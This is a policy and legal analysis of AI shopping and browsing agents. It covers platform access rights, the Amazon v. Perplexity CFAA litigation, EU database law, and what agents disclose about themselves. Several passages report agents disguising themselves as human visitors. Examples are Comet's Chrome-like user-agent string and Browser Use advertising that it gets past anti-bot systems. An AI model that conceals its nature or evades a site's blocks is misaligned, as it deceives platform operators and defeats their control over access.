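Agents can strain a site's volunteers as well as its servers. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Anthropic's model Claude, began editing Wikipedia articles and writing new ones. Volunteer reviewers flagged it, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles, since hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers. Wikipedia can let almost anyone edit partly because writing an article takes a person at least as long as checking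 one. An agent removes that balance even if it writes well and adds little load to the servers.

Supporters can reply that an agent inherits its user's limits along with her rights. This works for written limits, but many limits on people were never written down because nobody could exceed them. An online shop, for example, had no need to forbid customers from opening nine thousand pages in an afternoon. An agent that inherited only the written rules could therefore do far more than its user could.

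So the "no more" in "no more, no less" has to cover what a person could practically do as well as what the rules allow. Agents can still work fast. An agent that reads thirty product pages in one minute instead of one hour puts the same total load on the shop, and saving that time is the reason to use it. Reading thirty thousand pages is a different request that needs new permission for the user. Bandara and colleagues would set such boundaries with rate limits. Their sample policy lets a personal agent read 100,000 tokens a day for free, where a token is a piece of text about the size of a short word.

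### The owner's right to decide who enters

A platform could accept every premise and still deny that it owes anyone a reason for turning an agent away. A householder may turn away a visitor without explaining why, and a website's owner might claim the same right over its servers. Chaffer recounts in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* that Amazon, in its complaint against Perplexity, called the company's conduct trespass and compared its code to a lockpick.

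Besides its machines, the owner also has a stake in what Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, calls "experiential control", the power to shape how people encounter a company's products on the way to buying them. As a small example, Amazon wrote in its letter that Comet did not offer customers the option of adding a product to a delivery already on its way, which can save time and shipments.

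Pattison and colleagues accept that site owners have legitimate interests in keeping servers stable, preventing fraud and choosing their business partners, and that these can justify proportionate limits on agents. Beyond those interests, owners are left claiming a right to decide how people reach a site's content. Pattison and colleagues think this claim is hard to reconcile with the use of screen readers and ad blockers. They add that platforms often present themselves as neutral meeting places, partly to avoid blame for what their users do. They argue that a company claiming neutrality for that purpose should not also dictate how users reach what it hosts. They concede that US competition law recognises no general duty to help rivals, and they argue for changing the law.

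Boulos (2025) goes further in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, arguing that large platforms have power over people's daily lives comparable to a government's, and that users therefore need a right not to face discrimination because of the tools they use. Boulos is one of Pattison's co-authors and works for Imbue, which builds agents.

The householder comparison overlooks that the shop has already let the customer in. It sells to her, stores her card and sends her advertisements, but objects to the software she brought with her. Zhang and Xu frame this in terms of property. They argue that the shop keeps its servers, code and data either way, and that the parties dispute only who decides how she operates her account. If the agent runs in her own browser, she can make a property claim too, because the computer is hers. She cannot make that claim if the agent runs on the operator's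 machines. In August 2026 a US appeals court, in the case Wu discusses, also gave weight to where the software ran.

The neutrality reply fits a marketplace or a social network better than a shop that sells its own stock. It does not fit a personal blog at all, because a blogger who dislikes AI and shuts out every agent harms almost nobody. Amazon has a weaker claim to block agents without explanation because, as Wu points out, its own "Buy for Me" feature sends an agent to buy from other retailers' sites.

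Chaffer proposes that delegation should determine whom an agent acts for, and that platform permission should determine where it may act. This gives the platform the decision in dispute. Even perfect credentials are of little use to a user if no platform admits her agent. The property claim shows that owners may set conditions, and that small owners may set them freely, but not that a large platform may admit a customer and refuse her agent without giving a reason.

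### Screen readers, ad blockers, assistants and attorneys

Both sides argue by comparison, and how well a comparison holds depends on what the agent does. A screen reader turns the page a site has sent into speech or braille for a blind user, who still decides what to click. An ad blocker also works on the user's side of the connection, though at some cost to the site. Both tools have met opposition, and Educated Guesswork mentions that the publisher Axel Springer sued the maker of an ad blocker. They are good precedents for an agent that reads a page and reports back, but weaker ones for an agent that buys things because, as Zhang and Xu observe, a browser extension typically leaves the user to decide on and carry out each transaction.

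A human assistant does nearly everything a shopping agent does, and shops have never asked whether the person placing an order was the one who would use the product. But an assistant works at human speed, serves one employer or a few, and can be held personally responsible for fraud. These facts protected shops without a written rule.

A power of attorney is a document that authorizes one person, the attorney, to act for another in matters such as banking or selling a house. The document can list what the attorney may do, the bank can ask to see it, and the person who gave it can revoke it. That person is answerable for what the attorney does within its limits. European law treats software similarly. According to Tech Policy Press, an agent's click on "I agree" binds the user only if the agent acts under a mandate that is effective against third parties and the site has given the usual chance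 to review and correct the order.

This last comparison suits agents that spend money or sign contracts. A platform that admits such an agent gets a grant of authority it can check and a customer who has to pay. The platform may also refuse the agent, just as a bank need not act on a document it cannot verify. A formal mandate would be excessive for reading a public page, for which the screen reader is the closer precedent.

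### Four hard cases

**A paywalled article summarised for its subscriber.** A subscriber asks her agent to read a paywalled article and give her the main points. She has paid, and a human assistant could do the same for her with a newspaper. Bandara and colleagues would let the agent inherit the subscription through a credential that permits personal use and forbids training and redistribution, and the publisher would keep her fee. The delegation argument applies well here, provided that the operator does not keep the text and use it to answer other people. It applies less well to a request to summarise the entire archive, for the same reason that it did not cover nightly reading of everything on a ten-euro subscription.

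**Results pooled across many users.** Suppose an operator's agents check washing machine prices for ten thousand customers, and the operator stores the results and answers the next customer from its own database. This may reduce the load on the shop, since one visit serves many people. But the database belongs to the operator, and no single customer asked for it. Pooling fails Fradkin and Imas's condition on data, and Bandara and colleagues place it outside the proxy principle. For published content, they suggest paying collectively, as music streaming services pay royalties. Pooling could still be acceptable, for instance because the prices are public facts, but the operator would have to make that case on its own behalf. Pooling paywalled text would amount to sharing one subscription among thousands of people.

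**Limited tickets bought at machine speed.** Five thousand concert tickets go on sale at noon, first come, first served, and an agent buys two for its user within a second. It can meet all four of Fradkin and Imas's conditions, because it uses her browser, follows her instructions, identifies itself and collects nothing extra. It also obeys the limit of two tickets per person. But it harms the fans who are still typing, and conditions about the user and the platform do not protect those fans.

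First come, first served was reasonably fair because people click at similar speeds. Each buyer was entitled to an equal chance, so an agent that always wins takes more than its user was entitled to. Giving everyone an agent might not restore equality, since Pattison and colleagues cite early evidence that weaker agents lose out when they negotiate with stronger ones. The seller has good reason to keep agents out of such a queue. It could also collect requests for a day and then draw lots. Speed would then give no advantage and people could use agents without harming anyone, so a total ban is hard to justify where a draw is practical.

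The shopping agent finds the washing machine and hands the delivery booking to an agent run by another company. The customer chose the shopping agent's operator but may never have heard of the other company. The draft AI AGENT Act would bar an agent from passing on any authority without the user's express, specific and revocable consent, according to a summary by the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

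Requiring the user's consent is sensible where a new company gains access to her account. An agent should not be able to pass on more authority than it has, so one allowed to spend 600 euros cannot authorize another to spend 700, and both should lose their authority when she revokes it. Asking for consent at every small step would be a nuisance, though, and *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story* warns that people pestered for permissions will simply grant them. One consent should be enough when an operator splits a task among copies of its own agent, because no new party is involved. A platform can fairly refuse a second company's agent that cannot show a chain of consent leading back to the user.

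### A presumptive right

The ticket queue and the bereaved parents' forum show that users do not have an absolute right to send an agent anywhere they may go themselves. The main supporters of a right to send agents do not ask for an absolute one. The opposite view, that users have no such right and platforms may refuse agents at will, depends on a property claim that is too broad, since it would also let platforms forbid screen readers.

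The presumption remains that a user may send an agent to do what she is entitled to do herself, for her own purposes and on a scale the service could expect from her, unless the platform has a good reason to refuse. Risks to the platform and to other people, on which Pattison and colleagues concentrate, can defeat this presumption. So can an operator that pursues its own business, which is Wu's focus. Both grounds are needed because an agent loyal to its user can still crash a server, and an agent can treat the platform well while being disloyal to its user.

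Zhang and Xu give an economic argument for making the right conditional. In their model, users, agent makers and platforms each put effort into making agents work before they know how they will share the gains. If the platform can shut agents out at will, it can later demand a large share, so users and agent makers invest too little. If users have an unconditional right, agent makers invest too little in safety, because part of any harm falls on others. Zhang and Xu propose protecting access only for agents that an independent certifier has found to be authorized, revocable, auditable and restrained in their use of data and bandwidth. Their simulations favour this arrangement, but they are illustrations based on assumed numbers. Certification would also have to work better than it did for website privacy policies.

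The model also implies that the presumption should vary in strength. It should be relatively strong for shopping, because comparing products takes people a long time and few others suffer if an agent does it. Zhang and Xu contrast shopping with messaging, using a dispute between the Chinese service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. An agent in someone's messages reads what her friends wrote, and they never agreed to that. A messaging platform therefore has a stronger case for keeping control, even though the user is as entitled to open her inbox as her shopping account.

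Any version of the presumption also requires the platform to know that a delegation exists. Pattison and colleagues accept that platforms cannot be expected to honour a delegation they cannot verify, so an agent that poses as a human customer loses much of its claim. But a platform that blocks every agent as soon as it identifies itself gives honest operators little reason to identify their agents.

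## Who enters the system in law: the user, the agent or its maker

A user can have a good claim to send her agent into her own account, and the visit may still break the law. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 to stop hacking and which carries criminal penalties and a right to sue. Applying it to an agent raises two separate questions: who "accesses" the platform's computer, and whether that access is authorized. The second answer can depend on the first, because the platform has already let the user in but may have refused the agent's operator permission in writing.

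### What a platform has to prove

A platform that sues under the part of the CFAA at issue here must show five things, which a law firm's note to clients, Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, lists:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It had no authorization, or went beyond the access it had.
3. It obtained information by doing so.
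4. The information came from a protected computer.
5. The loss came to at least $5,000 within one year.

Protected computers include any that affect interstate or foreign commerce, so an online shop's servers qualify. California has a similar law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). It also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission causes someone else's computer "to be accessed", according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026).

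Before AI agents, the parties rarely argued about who had entered. As Wu observes, they nearly always fought over authorization.

### Four cases before AI agents

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* is the closest older case to an AI agent acting in a user's account. Power Ventures ran a site that combined a person's social networks in one place and, with its users' permission, sent messages through their Facebook accounts. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power switched to new ones. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can turn that person away despite the friend's permission. The court assumed without discussion that Power, rather than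 its users, had accessed Facebook's computers.

The Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a licence plate database in return for money, against his department's policy. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and the policy restricted only his purpose. It described authorization as a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether a contract can close the gate or whether that takes a technical barrier.

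The company hiQ collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that scraping public data was probably not access "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The trial court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages against hiQ.

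*Meta v. BrandTotal*, also from 2022, did depend on access. A federal trial court found that the 2021 version of UpVoice, a browser extension, did not access Meta's servers, because it only read and collected data that Meta had already sent to the computers of users who installed it.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer. It has an optional agent, the Assistant, and the courts' treatment of it depends on how the two work together. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, sets out the process that the Ninth Circuit described:

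1. The user asks the Assistant to find or buy something on Amazon.
2. Her browser requests the page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers return an instruction for navigating the page.
5. The Assistant carries out the instruction in her browser, which contacts Amazon again if the step requires it.

Perplexity's servers therefore choose the steps but never connect to Amazon's servers. Perplexity also said that the user's login details stay on her device (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

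In late 2024, Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents. Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Amazon alleged that the Assistant used the same user-agent string as Google's Chrome browser, so Amazon could not tell the agent's visits from a customer's. Amazon blocked the Assistant, but only for a while. It sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October 2025 and sued in California four days later.

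### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until a case is decided. She thought the question was close but followed *Power Ventures*, reasoning that Perplexity needed permission from both the customers and Amazon. The customers had given theirs, but Amazon had withdrawn its own. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's store and from creating or taking over accounts for that purpose, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. It also required Perplexity to destroy data it had obtained from those parts of the store.

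Perplexity asked the judge to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond against Perplexity's losses, a sum based on its market valuation. She refused for lack of information, according to PPC Land. The ban never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit suspended it on 17 March while considering the appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

On appeal, Perplexity argued that none of its computers had ever entered Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at the checkout without making Apple the shopper. Amazon answered that Safari does not decide where to go next, whereas the Assistant acted on its own like an efficient human shopper. Amazon also argued that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant, so its actions were Perplexity's. Amazon called this "a textbook violation"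 of the law in its brief (quoted in Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*).

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and that Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers itself. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, as Stockopedia reported.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On 4 August 2026 the panel unanimously lifted the injunction. It took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren*, where the word means entering a computer system or a part of one. Perplexity's servers did not enter Amazon's, because only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers.

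Perplexity might still have entered through the Assistant. The court noted that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user accessed Amazon, with the tool's help. Perplexity did not enter merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

If software cannot enter a computer in the legal sense, someone else must have done so, but this reasoning does not settle whether it was the user or Perplexity. People can break into computers using software, so the ruling depends on the court's view that Perplexity's instructions were too little to make the tool Perplexity's own. The court did not say how much would be enough. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that the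 lack of a defined threshold could lead to inconsistent rulings and high defence costs.

The court's other argument is stronger. Because the CFAA is also a criminal statute, the rule of lenity requires judges to resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access had been unlawful, its customers might be guilty of aiding it merely for shopping in their own accounts. The court thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that.

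The panel treated the California claim the same way, but that conclusion seems less secure because CDAFA defines access more broadly. A company whose servers choose each click is arguably "causing" the access, even if the user asked the agent to shop.

Amazon also failed to show that it would suffer serious harm without an injunction. Its complaint that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product was too abstract, and customers would blame the Assistant for that anyway. Its evidence of a security risk was limited. The court added that barring the Assistant would give consumers less choice and needlessly hold back a new technology.

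The ruling is deliberately narrow. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. It also left open whether an operator with more control over its agent might itself access the system, and whether Amazon could sue in tort. In a footnote, the court preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. The court assessed only Amazon's chances of success on early evidence, so the case went back to the trial court.

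### Amazon's next moves

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a statement that server evidence contradicted. An error about Comet's design could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depends on which machines contacted Amazon's.

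Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before. Customers who sent it to the store saw a notice that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" broke the terms they had accepted. Constantin points out that the block and the new complaint both rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

### The same purchase with a different design

Suppose the washing-machine customer gives the same instructions to an agent whose browser runs in the operator's cloud. The agent makes the same clicks, but the operator's computer now contacts the shop, so the operator cannot rely on the fact that protected Perplexity. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises operators to avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their agents visit, and Cooley sees more risk in agents that do not use the customer's computer as a relay.

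The operator could still argue that the customer enters the system. Goldman points to *Cablevision*, a case about a remote video recorder, in which a court held that the subscribers made the copies because they pressed the button, although the company ran the equipment. But that was a copyright case, and *Power Ventures* is closer to this situation. If a court followed *Power Ventures*, an operator that the shop had refused access would probably lose on anything behind a login, but *hiQ* would still protect the operator on public product pages.

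Now suppose the customer only tells her agent to keep the household running. Weeks later the washing machine breaks, and the agent picks a shop she has never heard of, opens an account and orders a replacement. It is hard to say that either she or the operator, which knew nothing about the purchase, intentionally accessed the shop's computer, and the agent is not a person. A court might find that nobody had the intent the CFAA requires. It might instead decide that an operator whose system makes so many choices controls the agent, a possibility the Ninth Circuit left open.

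At the other extreme, a user can run both the agent and its AI model on her own computer. Then no operator takes part in the visit, and the agent's maker has only written software.

The table compares the August reasoning with the two competing rules on permission. In every row, the user has a valid account and the platform has told the operator to stay out. The Ninth Circuit has ruled only on the design in the first row.

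| Design | Who enters, on the August reasoning | If the operator needs both permissions | If the operator inherits the user's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the user's browser, guided by the operator's servers | The user | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Logged-in browser in the operator's cloud | Undecided, probably the operator | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Cloud browser that reads only public pages | Undecided, probably the operator | Probably lawful, because of *hiQ* | Lawful |
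| Agent in the user's browser that also copies account data for the operator's business | Undecided, depends on the operator's control | Unlawful | Unlawful as to the copying |
| Agent and model both on the user's computer | The user | No operator enters | No operator enters |

A test based on which machine makes the connection is easy to apply, but it gives operators an incentive to build agents that are hard to detect. Under the August ruling, the legally safest design is an agent in the customer's own browser, which is also the kind that shops find hardest to tell from a human visitor. The browser's location also has little to do with what shops fear, because an agent can place a mistaken order or collect data for its maker wherever the browser runs.

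### Permission from both, or permission inherited

The rule that an operator needs both permissions has a sensible basis. A platform holds data about many people and has to protect the whole system, so one customer's consent cannot cover all the interests involved. Goldman asks why the law should not back a refusal as clear as Amazon's, given that owners need this power against hostile visitors. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a Comet user is already Amazon's customer, whereas a delivery app brings the app's customers to the restaurant.

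The trouble with this rule is that a platform can turn an ordinary purchase into a possible federal crime by sending a letter refusing access, whatever its reason for objecting. Goldman expects owners to claim more of any such power than they need. EFF, a digital rights group, says that large companies already use the CFAA against developers who merely build new ways for people to reach websites.

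Several organisations supported Perplexity in the Ninth Circuit. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, asked the court to reverse the injunction. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined, made the same request. The judges relied on EFF's description of how Comet works. Trade associations for retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs.

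Wu proposes instead that the operator be presumed to inherit its user's permission, wherever the browser runs. Wu gives three reasons. First, under agency law, a delegate may do what the task requires, and a program is only an instrument of whoever uses it. Second, *Van Buren* distinguishes between entering a system and the manner or purpose of using it, and a ban on one kind of software concerns the manner. Third, a criminal law must give fair warning, which it cannot do if guilt depends on where software runs.

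In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a support company used automated tools to download Oracle's files for customers who were entitled to them, although Oracle's terms prohibited the tools. The Ninth Circuit held that the company had not violated California's computer access law (CDAFA), because the customers were entitled to the files and only the method of downloading broke the terms. The court reached the opposite result in *Power Ventures*, but in that case Facebook had also told the company to stop accessing its site.

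Some of Wu's reasons are stronger than others. *Van Buren* was about a man using his own login, and the Court declined to say whether contractual limits can count as gates. Fair warning is a good argument for the customer but a weaker one for an operator that has received a cease-and-desist letter. The presumption is also not the law, since the August panel left *Power Ventures* in place and trial courts in the Ninth Circuit must still follow it once they reach the question of authorization.

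The presumption is still the better of the two rules for hacking law. Under it, the law would reach an operator that used a customer's login to build its own price database, but not one that used the login to buy her a washing machine. Wu argues that Comet's alleged disguise should not change the result, since it served only to complete customers' orders. That seems right for a criminal statute, but there is more reason to count concealment against the operator in a civil claim, where a court can weigh how both sides behaved.

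### What contract can do

A platform that cannot use the CFAA can still enforce its terms, but mainly against its own customers, because they are the ones who agreed to them. It can close the account of anyone who sends an agent, and Amazon's terms allow this. Wu notes that nothing in the court record suggests Amazon has done so to a Comet user. A shop that enforces its terms against customers loses their business, which discourages it from acting on trivial breaches. For the customer, though, losing an old account may be a disproportionate penalty for one purchase by an agent.

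Platforms could also sue their customers. HaystackID, a company that manages evidence for lawsuits, cites the technology writer Mike Masnick's warning that platforms might pursue users much as the recording industry once did. Such a user might struggle to defend herself because her instructions to the agent and the log of its clicks may be stored on the operator's servers, where she cannot easily get them.

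A platform can sue an agent's operator for breach of contract only if the operator has accepted the platform's terms itself, as hiQ had. Otherwise the platform can claim that the operator knowingly induced customers to break their contracts, a tort called interference. A warning letter helps to prove that the operator knew. The platform must still show damage, which is difficult for a shop that has sold its goods at full price.

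Companies that supply software have lost such disputes before. Goldman mentions a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, which gave ticket brokers software for grabbing scarce seats and relayed their requests through many internet addresses. The August ruling does not prevent a similar result for an AI agent under laws other than the CFAA.

### Trespass to a server

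Trespass to chattels is the old tort of interfering with someone else's movable property, and US courts have applied it to servers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California barred an auction comparison site from crawling eBay's listings. Bidder's Edge made about 100,000 requests a day, at most about 1.5% of the requests eBay received. The judge accepted that this did little harm alone, but he reasoned that if he allowed it, other companies would do the same, and together they could slow eBay's system or bring it down.

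The California Supreme Court applied a stricter test for trespass in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee had sent six critical emails to as many as 35,000 staff addresses, despite being told to stop. The court held, by four votes to three, that this was not trespass, because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their working. The time staff wasted reading the emails did not count as an injury to the computers.

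An agent that reads thirty product pages and buys a washing machine does no more harm to a server than Hamidi's emails did, so under California law the shop would have no trespass claim, however clearly it had refused the agent access. A large number of agents could change that. Ten thousand agents that each check a price once a minute make 14.4 million requests a day, 144 times as many as Bidder's Edge made. But modern servers can handle far more traffic than eBay's could in 2000, so the shop would still have to show that the load slowed its site or threatened to.

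It is less clear whose requests a court should add together. The *eBay* judge counted the requests that imitators might send, which would let a shop complain about an agent that sends few requests, just because other agents exist. Counting the requests from all the copies run by one operator would be fairer, because the operator can reduce them. Either way, trespass suits cases about too many requests better than the CFAA does, because the platform must prove harm to its system and the customer is not treated as a suspected hacker.

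### How European Union law differs

The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalize intentional access "without right" that infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Under the directive's recitals, a breach of terms of service should not by itself be grounds for prosecution. A shop therefore cannot make an agent's visit criminal under the directive merely by banning agents in its terms. If the agent evades a technical block, the case is harder and depends on national law.

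EU law can favour the platform on questions of contract. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a flight comparison site had taken data from Ryanair's website after ticking a box to accept terms that forbade it. The 1996 Database Directive gives users some rights that no contract can remove, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that those rights do not apply to a database that the directive does not protect. Ryanair was therefore free to restrict use by contract, subject to national law, which for a consumer's agent includes rules against unfair terms.

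The same directive creates a property right that US law lacks. Anyone established in the EU who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part. The owner can also stop repeated and systematic taking of small parts if it conflicts with normal use of the database or unreasonably harms the owner's interests. But a lawful user may extract insubstantial parts for any purpose, and a contract term that says otherwise is void. A customer whose agent reads thirty product pages could rely on this if the shop's catalogue qualifies for protection, although the directive does not say whether the shop may still ban her from using an agent. The owner of an unprotected database can impose stricter terms than the owner of a protected one.

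EU judges have also given operators a less helpful answer to the question of who acts. In *Innoweb v. Wegener* (2013), a search engine passed each user's query to several car sales sites in real time and combined the results. Although users started every search and each saw only a few advertisements, the Court of Justice held that the search engine's operator was reusing a substantial part of a car sales site's database. An agent service that searched many shops and presented their offers in one place could face the same claim.

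The court softened this rule in *CV-Online Latvia v. Melons* (2021), a dispute between a job site and a search engine for job advertisements. A database owner must now show that the reuse threatens its chance of recovering its investment, and judges must weigh that threat against other people's interest in access and innovation. An agent that buys from the shop is little threat to that recovery, but one that replaces the shop's search page for thousands of customers might be, particularly if the shop depends on advertising revenue.

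Since 2018, the EU's second Payment Services Directive has required banks to let licensed companies read a customer's account or start a payment with her consent, even if the bank has no contract with the company. The company must identify itself to the bank and may not use her data for other purposes. Supporters of a right to delegate propose similar conditions for AI agents. Outside competition law, online shops have no comparable general duty to give access, so the washing-machine customer could use the directive to let a licensed service pay from her bank account, but not to get her agent into the shop.

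## What an agent must say about itself and how it can prove it

The August ruling left Amazon free to set terms for agents, but a shop can apply such terms only to agents it recognises. Users also need shops to recognise their agents, because a shop cannot honour a customer's delegation to an agent it cannot distinguish from an ordinary browser. Disclosure by agents would help with both problems, but it would also make them easier to exclude, and some kinds of disclosure would expose their users.

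### Five possible disclosures

An agent could tell a platform that:

1. it is automated;
2. a particular company or person operates it;
3. it acts for a particular user;
4. it has come for a particular purpose;
5. it has authority to do certain things.

People who deal with an agent directly have the strongest interest in knowing that it is automated. Someone selling a used washing machine might spend an evening answering a buyer's questions but not want to do so for software. Websites also benefit, because they can set separate limits for agents and spare them the puzzles meant to keep bots out. The main drawback is that a declared agent is easier to block. In November 2025 Amazon added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the name under which ChatGPT fetches live information, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). TechCrunch's *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic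 browsing* noted that Amazon could also block Perplexity's Comet once Perplexity identified it, which Perplexity had refused to do.

An operator that declares its agents may therefore lose business to one that disguises them. That is a good reason to restrain platforms, but it does not justify deceiving them. Keeping quiet is not always deception. A screen reader does not announce itself, and an agent that fetches one public page for its user hardly needs to. The duty to disclose grows when somebody relies on the visitor being human, as people do when they read a product review, or a shop does when it checks an order for fraud. An agent that answers "yes" when asked whether it is human is deceiving the site, whatever it came to do.

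If an agent names its operator, a platform has someone to contact when the agent malfunctions, and it can add up the requests from all the copies that one company runs. But the platform can also use the name to discriminate, for instance by admitting the agents of companies that pay it a commission and refusing a rival's. People who run an agent on their own computers are their own operators, so a rule that every agent must name its operator would make them name themselves, while customers of a large AI company could stay anonymous because their agents would name the company.

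A platform that knows which user an agent serves can ban one fraudster without banning everyone else who uses the same agent. But people can read most of the web today without giving their names. If agents had to name their users, a woman whose agent looked up debt advice or the symptoms of a disease would leave her name with every site it read, and the sites could combine their records. A fair rule would not require an agent to reveal more about its user than she would reveal by doing the same thing herself. Her agent could then read a public page without identifying her, but would have to identify her account to place an order.

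An agent's purpose matters because a shop may welcome an agent buying a washing machine but object to one copying the catalogue. But a platform cannot check a stated purpose when the agent arrives, and a detailed one reveals the user's plans. For example, an agent that says it must buy a machine today weakens its user's bargaining position. A broad category such as "purchase for a user" gives the shop most of the information it needs.

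An agent's authority matters most when it spends money. The shop wants to know that the customer will have to pay, and the customer wants to limit what the agent can do if it makes a mistake. But revealing the limit to the shop can hurt her, because a shop that knows the agent may spend up to 600 euros has less reason to discount a machine that costs 590. Her card issuer could enforce the limit without revealing it, so the shop would learn only that the payment went through.

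These drawbacks suggest that an agent should disclose more as it does more. Chan, Kolt and colleagues took a similar view in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They proposed giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that others could use to look up its safety certifications or find out whom to contact after an incident. They thought identifiers were most warranted for systems that could have a large impact, such as those that make payments or contact people. An identifier for each instance would also let a shop stop one malfunctioning copy without blocking the operator's other agents.

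### What agents disclose now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* is the most detailed survey of current practice and describes 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept those that were publicly available, served general purposes and could carry out most of a task without supervision. Twelve were chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent. Five, such as Comet, worked mainly through a browser or on the user's device, and thirteen were business products for building agents.

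Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents from public documents, websites and demonstrations. Each researcher handled the same fields for every agent, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and 23% of them responded, but they sent substantive comments on only four agents. The researchers did not test how the agents behaved.

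| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default of telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| Operator publishes stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges | 7 |
| Agent uses a user-agent string like Chrome's and a home or local IP address | 6 |
| Agent signs its requests cryptographically | 1 |

Staufer and colleagues found no documentation of AI disclosure for the 21 agents in the first figure. This does not fully support their summary that most agents do not disclose that they are AI, because an agent may do things its maker never documented. Makers of business products generally leave disclosure to the companies that use them, so the person dealing with the agent may not be told by either one that it is AI.

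Six of the 30 agents resemble human visitors, which is probably a minimum because the Index covers only what companies publish. An agent can resemble a human visitor without trying to deceive anyone. If it runs in the user's own browser, it has an ordinary browser's user-agent string and the user's home IP address. But Browser Use, one of the 30, advertises that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests.

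### Amazon's block of Muse

A dispute over whether an agent identifies itself can hide a dispute over whether it may use a site at all, as it did when Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, on 20 September 2026. According to PPC Land, Muse runs its own browser on a cloud virtual machine, asks before it spends money and pays with a new card for each purchase. Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out of the service, and Meta declined. Amazon then complained that Muse captured customers' credentials and shopped without revealing that it was an agent or which company was behind it, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

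Meta had said that the credentials sit in a secure store and that the AI never sees the user's password. TechSpot reads Amazon's statement as partly contradicting this, but both could be true. Meta's system can hold a customer's password, which worries Amazon, even if the AI model never sees it.

Amazon has maintained since the Comet dispute that shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a platform's decision about whether to take part. Only the first demand concerns identification. If Muse had identified itself at every visit, Amazon could still have turned it away, and its earlier request to Meta suggests that it would have. Amazon also has a commercial motive to refuse agents, because advertisements have little effect on an agent that goes straight to a product. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue.

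Amazon's complaint about disclosure is still fair. When someone logs in from a machine in a data centre, the shop has to work out whether it is dealing with the customer's assistant or a thief with her password. Meta could have settled that by identifying Muse, but it had less reason to do so because Amazon had made clear that it did not want Muse in its store at all.

### Names that anyone can copy

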